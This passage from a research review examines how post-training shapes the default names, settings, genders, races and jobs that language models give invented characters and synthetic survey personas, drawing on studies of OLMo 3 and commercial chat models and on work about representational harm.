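Some of the training stories also came from other chat models. WildChat's answers are chatbot output, and several of the smaller sources are named after reasoning models, such as QwQ. If OLMo learned to write about lighthouses from those models, that would help explain why different companies' models share this default. It wouldn't explain where the first model got it, or why lighthouses appear so much more often in OLMo's stories than in its training examples.

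### The conjecture about safe stories

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may lead models to prefer the "safest" examples. Much of the fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data is fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and several topics include crude humor or adult content. A model trained to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual material would have to write something else, such as a quiet, inoffensive story about a lighthouse keeper. They did not test this idea and leave it as a question for future work. Gizmodo also reported it as a theory.

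An advantage of the conjecture is that it requires Elias only to be acceptable, not common. But avoiding unsafe stories is probably not enough by itself. For core words to reach 88% of what remains, training would have to rule out more than 95% of the post-training stories while keeping every one that contains a core word. The core stories aren't separated that neatly, since some fall within the topics that contain fan fiction and toilet humor. The data must also contain thousands of harmless stories about other people in other places, so something would still have to concentrate the output on a few of the harmless stories.

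The breakdown by dataset gives only weak hints. The highest rate of core words, 22.8%, is in a portion derived from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, but that portion has just 101 stories. A dataset for following several instructions at once, which has no obvious connection with safety, has almost as high a rate, 20.4% of 1,650 stories. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same stories, one with the safety examples and one without, and then prompt both for a story.

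### The missing run of the base model

Other researchers have described these results more confidently than the evidence allows. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Narrative Flattening* that the study traced the recurring names and settings to preference data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call it an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. But Hamilton and Mimno report no stories from the untuned OLMo 3 or from the checkpoints between its training stages. They attribute the pattern to post-training because the words are rare in the pretraining data, less rare in the post-training data and very common in the finished model's stories.

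That is reasonable circumstantial evidence, but a word's overall frequency doesn't determine what a base model writes after a particular opening. Elara may be rare across the web and still be a fairly likely name in the first line of a certain kind of fantasy story. Running the base model thousands of times on a few neutral openings would show whether the name was already common before tuning.

Base models may also learn these defaults directly from generated text as it spreads online. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'*, stories about a man with that name have appeared in self-published Amazon books, on YouTube and on fake news sites. The name Elara is rare enough in OLMo 3's pretraining data that generated text probably wasn't the main cause of the default in that model, but it could be in a base model trained on newer web text.

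*Narrative Flattening* compares training stages of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo by having the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints continue human stories cut off partway. One measure was how unevenly a story moves between topics, since human writers tend to stay on one topic and then jump to another. For stories from *The New Yorker*, this unevenness was 8% below the human level in the base model's continuations and 15% below after SFT, and it fell further in later training. This supports the view that post-training makes fiction more uniform. It can't show where the name Elara came from, because every model received at least the first 40% of a story, by which point the human author had usually named the characters.

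### From story heroes to survey respondents

The jobs in these stories, such as lighthouse keeper and clockmaker, probably reflect what models treat as a story more than whom they imagine as a typical adult. Asking for a persona can produce quite different jobs. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) used GPT-4o to invent ten personas, aged 27 to 50. Each had a different occupation, including software engineer, product manager, HR manager and business analyst, but all were white-collar workers in technology, business or management, with no plumbers or nurses. Ten is a tiny sample, and the strict alternation of men and women suggests that the personas weren't independent draws.

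There is more evidence on names, though most of it still concerns fictional people. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave models 30 requests for an invented expert, in fields from marine biology to ancient Rome. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in 66%, and GPT models had a weaker preference for Elara Voss, which peaked at 23%. Only two of the 30 prompts asked for a "realistic" or "plausible" name, and Gemini could have given other names for both, since 93% of 30 is about 28.

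Brzozowski and Chung offer limited evidence for their further claim that models invent fixed groups of people, with Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appearing together far more often than chance would predict. If true, this would matter to anyone generating households or work teams. When Sonnet 4 was asked for two people, Elena appeared in 60% of answers and Marcus in 30%, so the two would appear together in 18% if the names were chosen independently. They appeared together in 23%, a difference of one or two answers out of 30. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4, at 20% against an expected 10%.

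Some of Voss's naming prompts specify where the person lives, which makes them a little more like survey personas. Asked 100 times to name a woman living in York, Sonnet 4.5 called her Eleanor every time. Of 100 men living in York, 99 were Thomas and one was William. The surnames varied more, but nearly all were names like Hartley and Hargreaves, so a panel of York residents built this way would include hardly anyone whose name suggested family roots outside Britain. The prompt said the person was in a novel, though, which may have encouraged old-fashioned names.

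Models can also favor a few names when they aren't asked for a story. In Benji Smith's test, for example, 23.6% of the male names were Marcus, and with the plainest prompt Opus 4.5 gave Marcus about 100 times out of 100. The defaults under that prompt were familiar names such as James, Emma and Sophie, not Elara or Elias. Other models can be much more varied, as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment.

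Places are the least studied of the three attributes. The most common settings in the 20,000 stories, after the lighthouse, were a village and an attic, from which we can't infer the cities a model would choose for survey respondents. Neither Smith nor Brzozowski and Chung counted home towns.

Even for names, a default found with one prompt may not carry over to a very similar one. Sonnet 4.5 named every one of Voss's software developers Marcus Chen. It never used that name in response to Brzozowski and Chung's 30 requests for a single expert, though the experts requested included an AI researcher and a computer scientist.

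## The gender OLMo 3 assumes at each stage of training

Hamilton and Mimno had no stories from the base version of OLMo 3, so they could not show when in training the names it used most appeared. Gadhia and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter base model and its SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints, but recorded the characters' gender instead of their names.

They asked for life stories of people in 15 occupations: artist, author, carpenter, chef, doctor, engineer, entrepreneur, gardener, mechanic, nurse, professor, programmer, scientist, secretary and teacher. They deliberately included some jobs that are mostly male in US labor statistics but that the base model tended to assign to women, so an average over the 15 jobs would be a poor guide to jobs in general.

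Each profile gave an occupation and whether the person had attended university. The prompt also stated the person's gender in one setting and left it open in the other. Every checkpoint generated stories at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0. The open-gender setting used 30 profiles, with 20 stories for each combination of profile, checkpoint and temperature, or 9,600 stories. The stated-gender setting used 60 profiles with 10 stories for each combination, which brought the total to 19,200.

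Another language model, Flan-T5-XL, labeled each main character male, female or "none". For stories with a stated gender, its label was correct 90.5% of the time and named the opposite gender 5.5% of the time. Counting pronouns would have been worse, because 15.9% of those stories were in the first person with no gendered pronouns. But Flan-T5-XL could use any cue, and in a story with few cues it may have relied on the job, for example by labeling a nurse female. This would probably distort the differences between jobs more than the differences between checkpoints.

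### How much each stage changed the odds

Gadhia and colleagues estimated the odds of a female character (the number of women per man) with a regression that adjusted for job, education and temperature. It left out the stories labeled "none". Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RLVR. What this means in percentages depends on the starting point:

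| Women in base model's stories | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 20% | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% | 73% | 76% |
| 80% | 90% | 92% | 93% |

The same odds ratio can make the characters in one job more varied in gender and those in another less varied. An increase from 20% to 44% women raises the effective number of genders from 1.65 to 1.99, while an increase from 50% to 76% lowers it from 2 to 1.74.

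SFT accounts for about 73% of the total change on the log-odds scale, DPO for 16% and RLVR for 11%. The contributions of DPO and RLVR are uncertain. For a job that starts at 50% women, the 95% confidence intervals run from 63% to 76% after SFT, from 62% to 82% after DPO and from 68% to 82% after RLVR. The DPO interval contains the whole SFT interval, so these results don't show that preference tuning was the main cause, or even that it added to the effect of SFT. The overlap doesn't rule out a real increase either, since all three estimates share the same base model and profiles. A direct comparison of the SFT and DPO checkpoints would be more informative, but the paper compares each stage only with the base model.

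Other choices affected the character's gender about as much as a stage of training did. A university education doubled the odds of a female character. Higher temperatures lowered those odds, and the estimate implies that going from 0.2 to 1.0 would cut them by about 60%, reducing a 70% share of women to 48%. A low temperature favors the model's most likely outputs, so it turns a slight lean towards women into a strong one. Someone who generates personas at a low temperature to avoid errors may therefore get a more skewed population.

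### What changed between the base model and SFT

The largest step is also the hardest to interpret, because the base model received a different prompt. Its prompt described the planned story in the first person and ended with an opening such as "The carpenter is". The tuned checkpoints received an instruction to write the story. Both prompts mentioned filling in a name, gender and ethnicity. But a model that writes its own first sentence may begin with a name like Maria, whereas one that has to continue "The carpenter is" may indicate the character's gender later and in a different way. The three tuned checkpoints had the same prompt, so this problem affects only the comparison with the base model.

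The step also covers the two rounds of fine-tuning that Karouzos and colleagues describe, first on the Think version's reasoning examples and then on the Instruct dataset, Dolci-Instruct-SFT.

Gadhia and colleagues checked whether the second set could explain the shift. It contains 2,412,130 female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2,239,724 male ones, a female surplus of 7.7%. The true surplus may be smaller, because the count includes words with other meanings, such as "miss". When the examples mention one of the 15 occupations, the person is usually male. These findings would not lead one to expect the odds of a female character to more than double.

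This makes simple imitation of word frequencies unlikely, but it doesn't rule out the SFT data as the cause. The audit labeled the gender of people in each occupation using the user's request, whereas SFT trains the model to reproduce the answer. Users might write mostly about male engineers while the engineers invented in the example answers are women. A better audit would look only at answers that introduce a character whose gender the request left open. It would also need to include the Think examples.

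### Preference tuning in the first OLMo

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the original OLMo, gives a larger role to preference tuning. It compared the 7B base model with an SFT version and an Instruct version that had also been through DPO. The researchers generated more than three million texts about people in 220 occupations, kept those that used only male or only female words, and compared the share of women in them with the share in sentences about the same occupations in the base model's training text.

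On average, the share of women was 8.5 percentage points lower in the base model's output than in the training text. It was 10.5 points higher than in the training text for the SFT version and 27.1 points higher for the Instruct version. DPO therefore added 16.6 points, nearly as much as the 19.1-point rise from the base model to the SFT version.

The base model in this study also got its own prompts, unfinished sentences such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]". But the SFT and Instruct versions answered the same questions, so the prompts can't explain the 16.6-point difference between them. That difference is better evidence that preference tuning can shift a default gender than anything in the OLMo 3 results.

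Thaler and colleagues also counted gendered words in the preference data, including the rejected answers. The average imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. DPO trains the model on the contrast between the two sets, so it could push the model towards women even though both leaned male. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by balancing the pairs and repeating the training. Gadhia and colleagues did not audit OLMo 3's preference pairs, so the difference between the two models' DPO steps could come from the data, from how much SFT had already changed, or from chance.

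In the original OLMo, post-training brought the gender mix closer to even overall. On average, the more common gender in an occupation made up about 85% of the characters in the base model, 71% after SFT and 75% after DPO. SFT corrected much of the male majority, and DPO then produced a female majority in many occupations.

### Carpenters stay male

Women remained uncommon in some jobs. In the OLMo 3 stories, the odds that a carpenter was female were 0.006 times the odds for an artist, and the odds for a mechanic were 0.016 times those for an artist. The odds for secretaries were about eight times those for artists, and the odds for nurses were about seven times as high.

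The most male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have a female character during training. This finding comes from the shares that Gadhia and colleagues report for each job and checkpoint. The regression can't show whether this ranking changed, because it applies the same odds ratio for each stage to every job. For the other jobs, the base model already produced more women than US labor statistics would suggest, and the gap widened at each stage. Gadhia and colleagues use the statistics as a reference point, not a target, and some jobs only loosely match the official categories. For example, they compared entrepreneurs with "Managers, all other".

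Thaler and colleagues found a similar pattern. Compared with the training text, the Instruct version raised the share of women by about 52 percentage points in the life and social sciences, but by only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair.

Released chat models also write mostly female characters while keeping a familiar ranking of jobs from most male to most female. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten of these models for the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, 75 times per occupation. Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only five. But in all ten models, the ranking of jobs was closer to people's ratings of how masculine each job seems than to employment figures.

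Chen and colleagues suggest that SFT and RLHF caused the female majority. They cite GPT-2 XL, an older model without such training, which made 82% of its characters male. That model also had different training text and is much less capable, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training. OLMo 3 is a counterexample, since its base model assumed a higher share of women than the labor statistics show for nearly all of the 84 jobs on an early shortlist. The cause may be chatbot text in its newer training data or the wording of the prompt.

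Other studies of finished models found the same general pattern. *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (Spillner, 2024) found that 66% of ChatGPT's main characters were women across 66 occupations. Gadhia and colleagues also cite a 2025 master's thesis by Konstantina Timoleon, which compared several models with Swiss labor statistics and found that the models overrepresented women. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reports a modest excess of women on average across four models and 41 occupations, but too many men among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. These studies can't show which stage of training caused the pattern.

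### Why the stories became more varied

The stories became more varied on several measures as the characters became more female, so post-training did not simply narrow everything. The table shows how much each measure changed from the base model, in standard deviations, when the prompt left gender open.

| Measure | Characters | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of content | Women | +0.91 | +0.37 | +0.35 |
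| Variety of content | Men | +0.54 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| Variety of wording | Women | +0.76 | +1.12 | +0.99 |
| Variety of wording | Men | +0.77 | +1.09 | +0.98 |
| Token entropy | Women | +0.25 | +0.39 | +0.27 |
| Token entropy | Men | +0.25 | +0.38 | +0.24 |

Semantic diversity is variety of content, measured by the average distance in meaning between pairs of stories. Lexical diversity is variety of wording, measured by how few phrases the stories share. Token entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token, averaged over a story.

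Content variety was highest after SFT and fell after DPO, but remained higher than in the base model. This is consistent with preference tuning removing some of the variety that SFT added.

The rise in token entropy is hard to compare with the fall that Mohammadi measured in Llama 2, because the two models had different post-training and the entropy was measured differently. Mohammadi's figure covers 64 tokens of the same raw text and only the five most likely candidates for each token. Gadhia and colleagues used different prompts for the base and tuned models, included the whole vocabulary, and averaged over stories of up to about 300 words.

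Repetition could explain much of the difference. The base version of OLMo 3 used a much less varied vocabulary within each story than the tuned checkpoints did. When a model repeats a phrase, the next word is easy to predict, so entropy falls. Long stories leave more room for repetition than 64 tokens do, and low temperatures make it more likely; half of the stories were generated at temperatures of 0.2 or 0.5. If repetition does explain the difference, entropy rose after post-training partly because the model repeated itself less, which has little to do with how many kinds of people it can portray.

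The increase in variety of content is harder to explain, because Karouzos and colleagues found a decrease in the same 7B model. In their creative writing test, the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.28 after SFT, 0.23 after DPO and 0.20 after RLVR. Variety of wording rose in both studies, so only the results on content conflict. Temperature probably doesn't explain the conflict, since Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6, which is also the average of Gadhia and colleagues' four settings.

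The prompts are a more likely reason for the conflict. Gadhia and colleagues specified the job, the education, the topics to cover and the length, which may have left the base model with little to vary. With a looser creative writing prompt, a base model can write about quite different subjects, and much of that variety disappears when the model is trained to follow instructions. The two studies also used different models to measure distance in meaning. Applying the same measure to the outputs from both sets of prompts would show how much of the conflict remains.

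Gadhia and colleagues calculated variety separately for stories about women and stories about men, so none of these measures would show the loss of one gender.

Stating the gender in the prompt avoids the skewed default, but after post-training the stories about women were less varied in content than the stories about men. In the base model, the women's stories were more varied by about 0.2 standard deviations. After SFT they were less varied by about 0.5, and the gap stayed near that size after DPO and RLVR. Post-training had made the men's stories much more varied while adding little variety to the women's. A synthetic population with the right number of women could therefore still contain women who are more alike than the men.

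## Populations invented by released chat models

The OLMo studies counted one attribute at a time, mostly in stories. Each person in a synthetic population needs several attributes at once, such as an age, a race, a job and a place to live. These populations often come from commercial models whose earlier checkpoints outsiders can't run.

### People invented from a personality test

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five chat models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe the person behind each one. The questionnaire was a short form of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no questions, six for each of four scales: Extraversion, Neuroticism, Psychoticism and a Lie scale, which detects people who claim to be implausibly virtuous. The models had to write a "coherent and realistic bio" and fill in a name, age,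 gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, job, political orientation and location. The prompt specified none of these details and contained no request for variety. Each model went through all 826 questionnaires ten times.

GPT-4o simulated the answers to these questionnaires in an earlier study by the same group, based on the demographics of 655 female and 171 male Spanish university students with a mean age of about 19. The Lie scores are oddly uniform, averaging 5.9 out of 6, so nearly every simulated respondent claimed never to have cheated at a game or taken even a pin that belonged to someone else. Extraversion scores had a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 2.8, close to the largest possible with that mean, so most respondents must have scored near 0 or near 6.

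The questionnaires could therefore explain some of the similarity among the invented people, but not the differences between models, because all five models received the same answers.

| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White | Asian | Christian | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% | 89% | 3% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 29% | 99% | 0.6% | 13% | 0.1% |
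| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 3% | 62% | 35% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 78% | 0.02% | 99% | 0.9% | 61% | 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 76% | 33% |

(The paper's prose swaps the two Llama models' conservative shares, so the last column follows its tables.)

Llama 3.2 3B made every one of its 8,260 personas a white heterosexual man. GPT-4o's personas varied much more in gender but very little in race, with effective numbers of about three genders and 1.07 races. GPT-4o made 29% of its personas non-binary, far above the share in any national population. Only about 84 of the roughly 41,300 personas from the five models were Black, and GPT-3.5 produced nearly all of those.

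These proportions barely changed across the ten runs, with standard deviations of at most 2.6 percentage points. Regenerating a population from the same questionnaires would therefore produce much the same one.

A check on personality alone would not have revealed that 99% of GPT-4o's personas were white. When the personas took the questionnaire again, 93% to 99% of their answers matched the originals, depending on the scale. Part of that agreement is probably copying, because the biographies often restate the questions. But a research team could easily see the close match and conclude that the population was sound.

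### Ages, cities and jobs

The personas were on average between 28 and 32 years old, about a decade older than the students. Age is a weak test of accuracy here, since it is hard to infer from answers about debt and parties. Amidei and colleagues give no detailed figures for age, city or job. They report that the personas lived mostly in large US cities such as New York, Chicago, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with London as the only exception. The personas typically worked in finance, technology, design, research or health.

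For the only questionnaire the paper prints in full, the five models all invented white-collar workers aged 30 to 34: a 34-year-old writer in Boston, a 30-year-old marketing manager, a 32-year-old accountant in Minneapolis, and two technology workers, one aged 30 in Portland and one aged 32 in New York.

An average age of about 30 could come from a wide range of ages. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the full age distribution for another generated population: 68% of the people were in their thirties, 31% were in their forties, and about 1% were 50 or older. Five age bands appeared, but the population was only about as varied in age as one split evenly between two bands. Women and men were almost equally common. If 40% of the real population were 50 or older, each persona that age would need a weight of about 38 to match.

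### Maximum Psychoticism

Psychoticism is Eysenck's name for a trait associated with aggression and antisocial behavior. Amidei and colleagues changed the answers so that all 826 respondents had the highest possible psychoticism score, left the other scales unchanged, and generated five new populations with each model.

| Model | Non-binary, before and after | LGBTQ+, before and after | Progressive, before and after |
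|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% → 0.3% | 0.1% → 0.3% | 16% → 39% |
| GPT-4o | 29% → 89% | 30% → 94% | 35% → 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% → 97% | 3% → 99% | 9% → 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.02% → 0.4% | 0.02% → 3% | 37% → 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 65% → 99% |

None of the five models produced a conservative persona. Claude's personas went from 88% women to under 1%, and from 62% white to 6%. Most of them now had a race that the researchers classed as "other", which includes ambiguous answers. Llama 3.1 70B's personas went from 78% men to 94%, and from 2% atheist to 80%.

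Amidei and colleagues know of no research linking high Psychoticism to LGBTQ+ identity, and worry that the models are attaching an antisocial trait to a minority. The models may instead be responding to the unconventional views in the questionnaire answers they were given. The prompt didn't name the scale, and the answers that raise the Psychoticism score include being willing to take drugs with strange effects, wanting to do away with marriage, and preferring to go one's own way rather than follow rules. The paper's example from GPT-4o is Alex Carter, a non-binary freelance artist in Portland who finds marriage outdated and doesn't worry about debt.

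So the models may have associated non-binary people with being unconventional more than with being antisocial. This would still be a stereotype and would distort a synthetic population just as much. Changing the six answers one at a time would show which matter. If the marriage question accounted for most of the change, for example, the association with antisocial behavior would look much weaker.

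Raising Neuroticism to its maximum had smaller effects. It increased the share of women among Claude's personas from 88% to 98% and the share of non-binary people among GPT-4o's personas from 29% to 40%.

### Race when the prompt gives a job

In contrast to these results, *Generating the Modal Worker* found that chat models invented too few white people. Its prompt asked for a profile of someone in a given job in the United States, without requesting demographic balance, and the researchers compared the profiles with US labor statistics. Averaged over 41 jobs and four models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium), the share of white workers was too low by 31 percentage points and the share of Black workers by 9. Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

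Part of the white shortfall comes from a difference in counting. In the labor statistics, a Hispanic worker can also be counted as white, while the models gave fewer than 1% of personas more than one label. This can't explain the whole shortfall, though. Among Mistral's biologists, the share of white people was 84 percentage points lower than in the labor statistics, and the share of Asian people was 87 points higher.

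The two studies used different models and prompts, so it isn't clear why their results on white people were opposite. Black people were underrepresented or almost absent in both.

The personas in *Generating the Modal Worker* were also very similar within each job. In the median job, DeepSeek gave 97% of personas the same race, compared with 86% for Mistral, 79% for GPT-4 and 62% for Gemini. DeepSeek and Mistral gave everyone in the median job the same gender. Even Gemini, whose racial variety was close to that of the real workforce on average, made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. A population built from all 41 jobs could look reasonably mixed while almost everyone in each job had the same race and gender.

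The personas' salaries depended on the job and hardly at all on gender. In the labor statistics, the median pay gap across the jobs compared was $7,592 in men's favor, but it was zero for three of the four models. A simulation of attitudes to unequal pay that used these personas would therefore start with a workforce that has almost no gender pay gap.

### Measuring associations between attributes

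Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, measured this kind of dependence between attributes in 120,000 personas, 10,000 from each of 12 OpenAI and Mistral models. They used Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two sets of categories are associated:

V = √( χ² / (n · min(k − 1, r − 1)) )

Here n is the number of personas, and k and r are the numbers of categories in the two attributes, such as job and gender. χ² is the sum of (actual − expected)² / expected over all combinations of categories, where "actual" is the number of personas in a combination and "expected" is the number it would contain if the two attributes were unrelated.

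Cramér's V measures how strongly two attributes are associated, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when the association is as strong as possible. Suppose a population has 100 women and 100 men, and half the people are nurses and half are engineers. If gender and job were unrelated, each combination would contain 50 people. If 80 of the women are nurses and 80 of the men are engineers, each count differs from 50 by 30. Then χ² = 4 × 30²/50 = 72, and V = √(72/200) = 0.6.

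V doesn't show which groups are missing. If all 200 people were white, the association between gender and job could still be 0. In a population of only white men, like the one from Llama 3.2 3B, the association between gender and job can't be calculated, because with one gender the formula divides zero by zero. A high V isn't always an error. Most real nurses are women, so a population that matched the real workforce would score above zero.

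Cao and colleagues' prompt also makes their study unsuitable for finding defaults. It began "Brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles", which asks the model to depart from its default, and the profiles in each list weren't independent draws. The researchers then removed duplicates, about a fifth of Mistral Medium's 10,000 profiles. This is reasonable for a study of associations, but the duplicates would be some of the most useful evidence in a study of defaults.

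Even when asked for diversity, the models produced familiar gender divisions in jobs. Men clustered in engineering, skilled manual work and driving, and women in creative work and healthcare. For men and women to have the same distribution of jobs, between 27% (GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano) and 45% (Mistral Medium) of one gender's personas would have to change occupation category. Non-binary personas had the narrowest range of jobs. Mistral Medium put 57% of them in creative work and design, and GPT-5 mini put 41% in IT and software.

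### Changes across generations and debiasing prompts

To compare associations across pairs of attributes, Cao and colleagues rescaled V using published thresholds for small, medium and large effects. They call a rescaled score above 1 "very high". The averages below cover 16 pairs, which match each of name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation with each of social class, education, job and main interest.

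| Model | Average of 16 pairs | Gender and job | Ethnicity and job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 1.07 | 1.37 |

The associations weakened up to GPT-4o and then grew stronger than in GPT-3.5. Model size had no consistent effect. The smallest GPT-5 model averaged only 0.71, but among the GPT-4.1 models the largest had the lowest score.

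GPT-5's profiles were also more varied in wording than GPT-4o's. They used 1,128 different descriptions of ethnicity and 1,384 job titles, compared with 57 and 334 for GPT-4o, and only three of GPT-5's profiles were duplicates. Someone reading through the profiles might well judge GPT-5's population the more diverse, although ethnicity predicted job much more strongly in it. (Cao and colleagues grouped the descriptions into six ethnicities and 18 job categories before calculating V.)

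They also tested a debiasing prompt, which told the model to represent diversity in gender, age, ethnicity, background, ability and region, and to avoid stereotypes. None of the 16 associations weakened significantly. The tests were apparently one-sided, for a reduction only, and 14 of the 16 p-values were above 0.5, which would mean that those associations became slightly stronger on average.

This is weak evidence against debiasing prompts in general. The original prompt had already asked for diverse profiles, so the new instruction had less to change. Most of the instruction was also about which groups should appear, and a model could follow that part fully without weakening the link between gender and job. An audit of defaults would have to start with a prompt that doesn't mention diversity, then count the groups with and without the instruction.

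### Newer models and the missing base models

Most of the models in these audits are now old. GPT-5, the newest generation that Cao and colleagues tested, came out in 2025, and comparable audits of 2026 models are hard to find.

*PersonaFactory* (2026) presents a bank of 743,010 personas from 177 countries, generated with newer models such as Gemma 4 31B. It balanced gender and set quotas for countries, but did not control age or education in the same way. *PersonaFactory* reports that the personas are younger, better educated and more comfortable with digital technology than a representative population, with many students and technology workers. These skews remained after a filter removed near-duplicates and limited how many personas could share a profile type. The bank was not designed to test models' default personas, but its skews in age and work resemble those that Amidei and colleagues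 found in older models.

Current models also fill in personal details. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, three facts about a user and set them tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the user's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims about the user lacked adequate support in those facts. Sun and colleagues classed about 31% of claims as pure invention and about 11% as stereotypes. They did not test whether a model invented the same details for different users, which would make a population narrow.

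In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) ran a much simpler test on even newer models, asking 105 models, some as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one item from each of 96 categories. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. Occupation was one of the two exceptions, with "doctor" making up 32% of the models' answers and 33% of people's.

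Country was the other exception. The people were American undergraduates, and two-thirds of them named the United States, but the models named it in only two of 820 answers. The older models in Amidei and colleagues' study put most of their invented people in US cities. Both the models and the tasks differed, and the country a model names when asked for any country may have little to do with where it puts an invented person.

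Neither Amidei and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues tested a base model, so their results can't show that post-training caused the skews or associations. Even the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 could have come from new pretraining text.

Parikh ran the census on base models and later checkpoints. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the 105 models' most common answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after SFT and 58% after DPO, then stayed at 57% after reinforcement learning. Part of the rise after SFT may come from the model learning to answer the question. When Parikh compared the probabilities of about six popular answers per category, the base model already ranked the most common one first in 68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and SFT did not raise that share. SFT therefore seems to have made the model more likely to give answers it already favored. The categories were mostly things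 like trees and tools, but the same checkpoints could just as easily generate people's ages, races, jobs and home cities.

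## How a narrow synthetic population can harm the people it represents

Only about 0.05% of the personas that GPT-4o invented for Amidei and colleagues were Black. Each population had 826 personas, so the expected number of Black personas was 0.4. If the draws were independent, about two in three populations would have had none. Because the personas aren't real, their absence can harm real people only indirectly, through the picture the population gives of them or through decisions based on it.

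### Allocation and representation

Kate Crawford, Solon Barocas, Hannah Wallach and Aaron Shapiro drew a similar distinction in 2017, in work that Crawford presented at a machine learning conference. In an interview with Microsoft Research (2018), Crawford explained that computer scientists had mostly studied allocative harm, in which a biased system denies someone a job, bail or credit. Representational harm affects how a group is seen and can occur without anyone losing a job. One of Crawford's examples was an image search for "CEO" that returned mostly white men in suits, and in which the first woman was often a CEO Barbie doll.

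*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists Crawford's five kinds of representational harm: stereotyping, under-representation, denigration, failures of recognition, and ex-nomination. Ex-nomination means treating a dominant group as so normal that nobody names it. In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues define representational harm to include failing to recognize that a group exists, which many researchers call erasure.

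Blodgett and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many papers never explained why the behavior they measured was harmful. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state what is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to treat representational harm as serious even when it doesn't lead to a lost job or loan.

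GPT-4o's 0.05% is clear evidence of erasure. If a transit agency tested a new fare on one of these populations, it would probably get no answers from simulated Black riders. If the agency then set the fare badly, real Black riders could lose money, which would be an allocational harm. Amidei and colleagues did not study such a decision.

The figure doesn't measure stereotyping, which means attaching a generalization to a group, or othering, which means portraying people as fundamentally different from an assumed "us". Both depend on what the personas are like, and only about four of GPT-4o's 8,260 personas were Black, far too few to show a pattern. These harms may become visible only after someone corrects the groups' shares of the population.

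### When the missing people appear

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) found in *Laissez-Faire Harms* that the role a prompt describes can change who appears in a story. They collected 500,000 short texts from five chat models from 2023, using 100 prompts about Americans at school, at work and in relationships. No prompt mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. Half described people of equal power, such as two partners on a date. The other half put one character in a stronger position, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

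Shieh and colleagues measured omission by dividing a group's share of the characters by its share of the US population. In the neutral workplace stories, the median ratio was 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters and 0.66 for Pacific Islanders. White characters had a ratio of 1.34. GPT-4o's Black personas would have a ratio of about 0.004, since Black people make up about 13.5% of the population in their census figures.

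The characters' race is an estimate from their first names. In Florida voter records, for example, about 75% of people named Sarah are white, so each Sarah counted as three-quarters of a white character. But the change between roles is easy to see from the names alone. These are the counts in the school stories:

| Name | Neutral story | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
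| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

Maria appeared more often than John across all the school stories, but 94% of the Marias were struggling students. Counting names or ethnicities would not reveal this. Amari, a mostly Black name, was an exception, but only PaLM 2 used it for star students.

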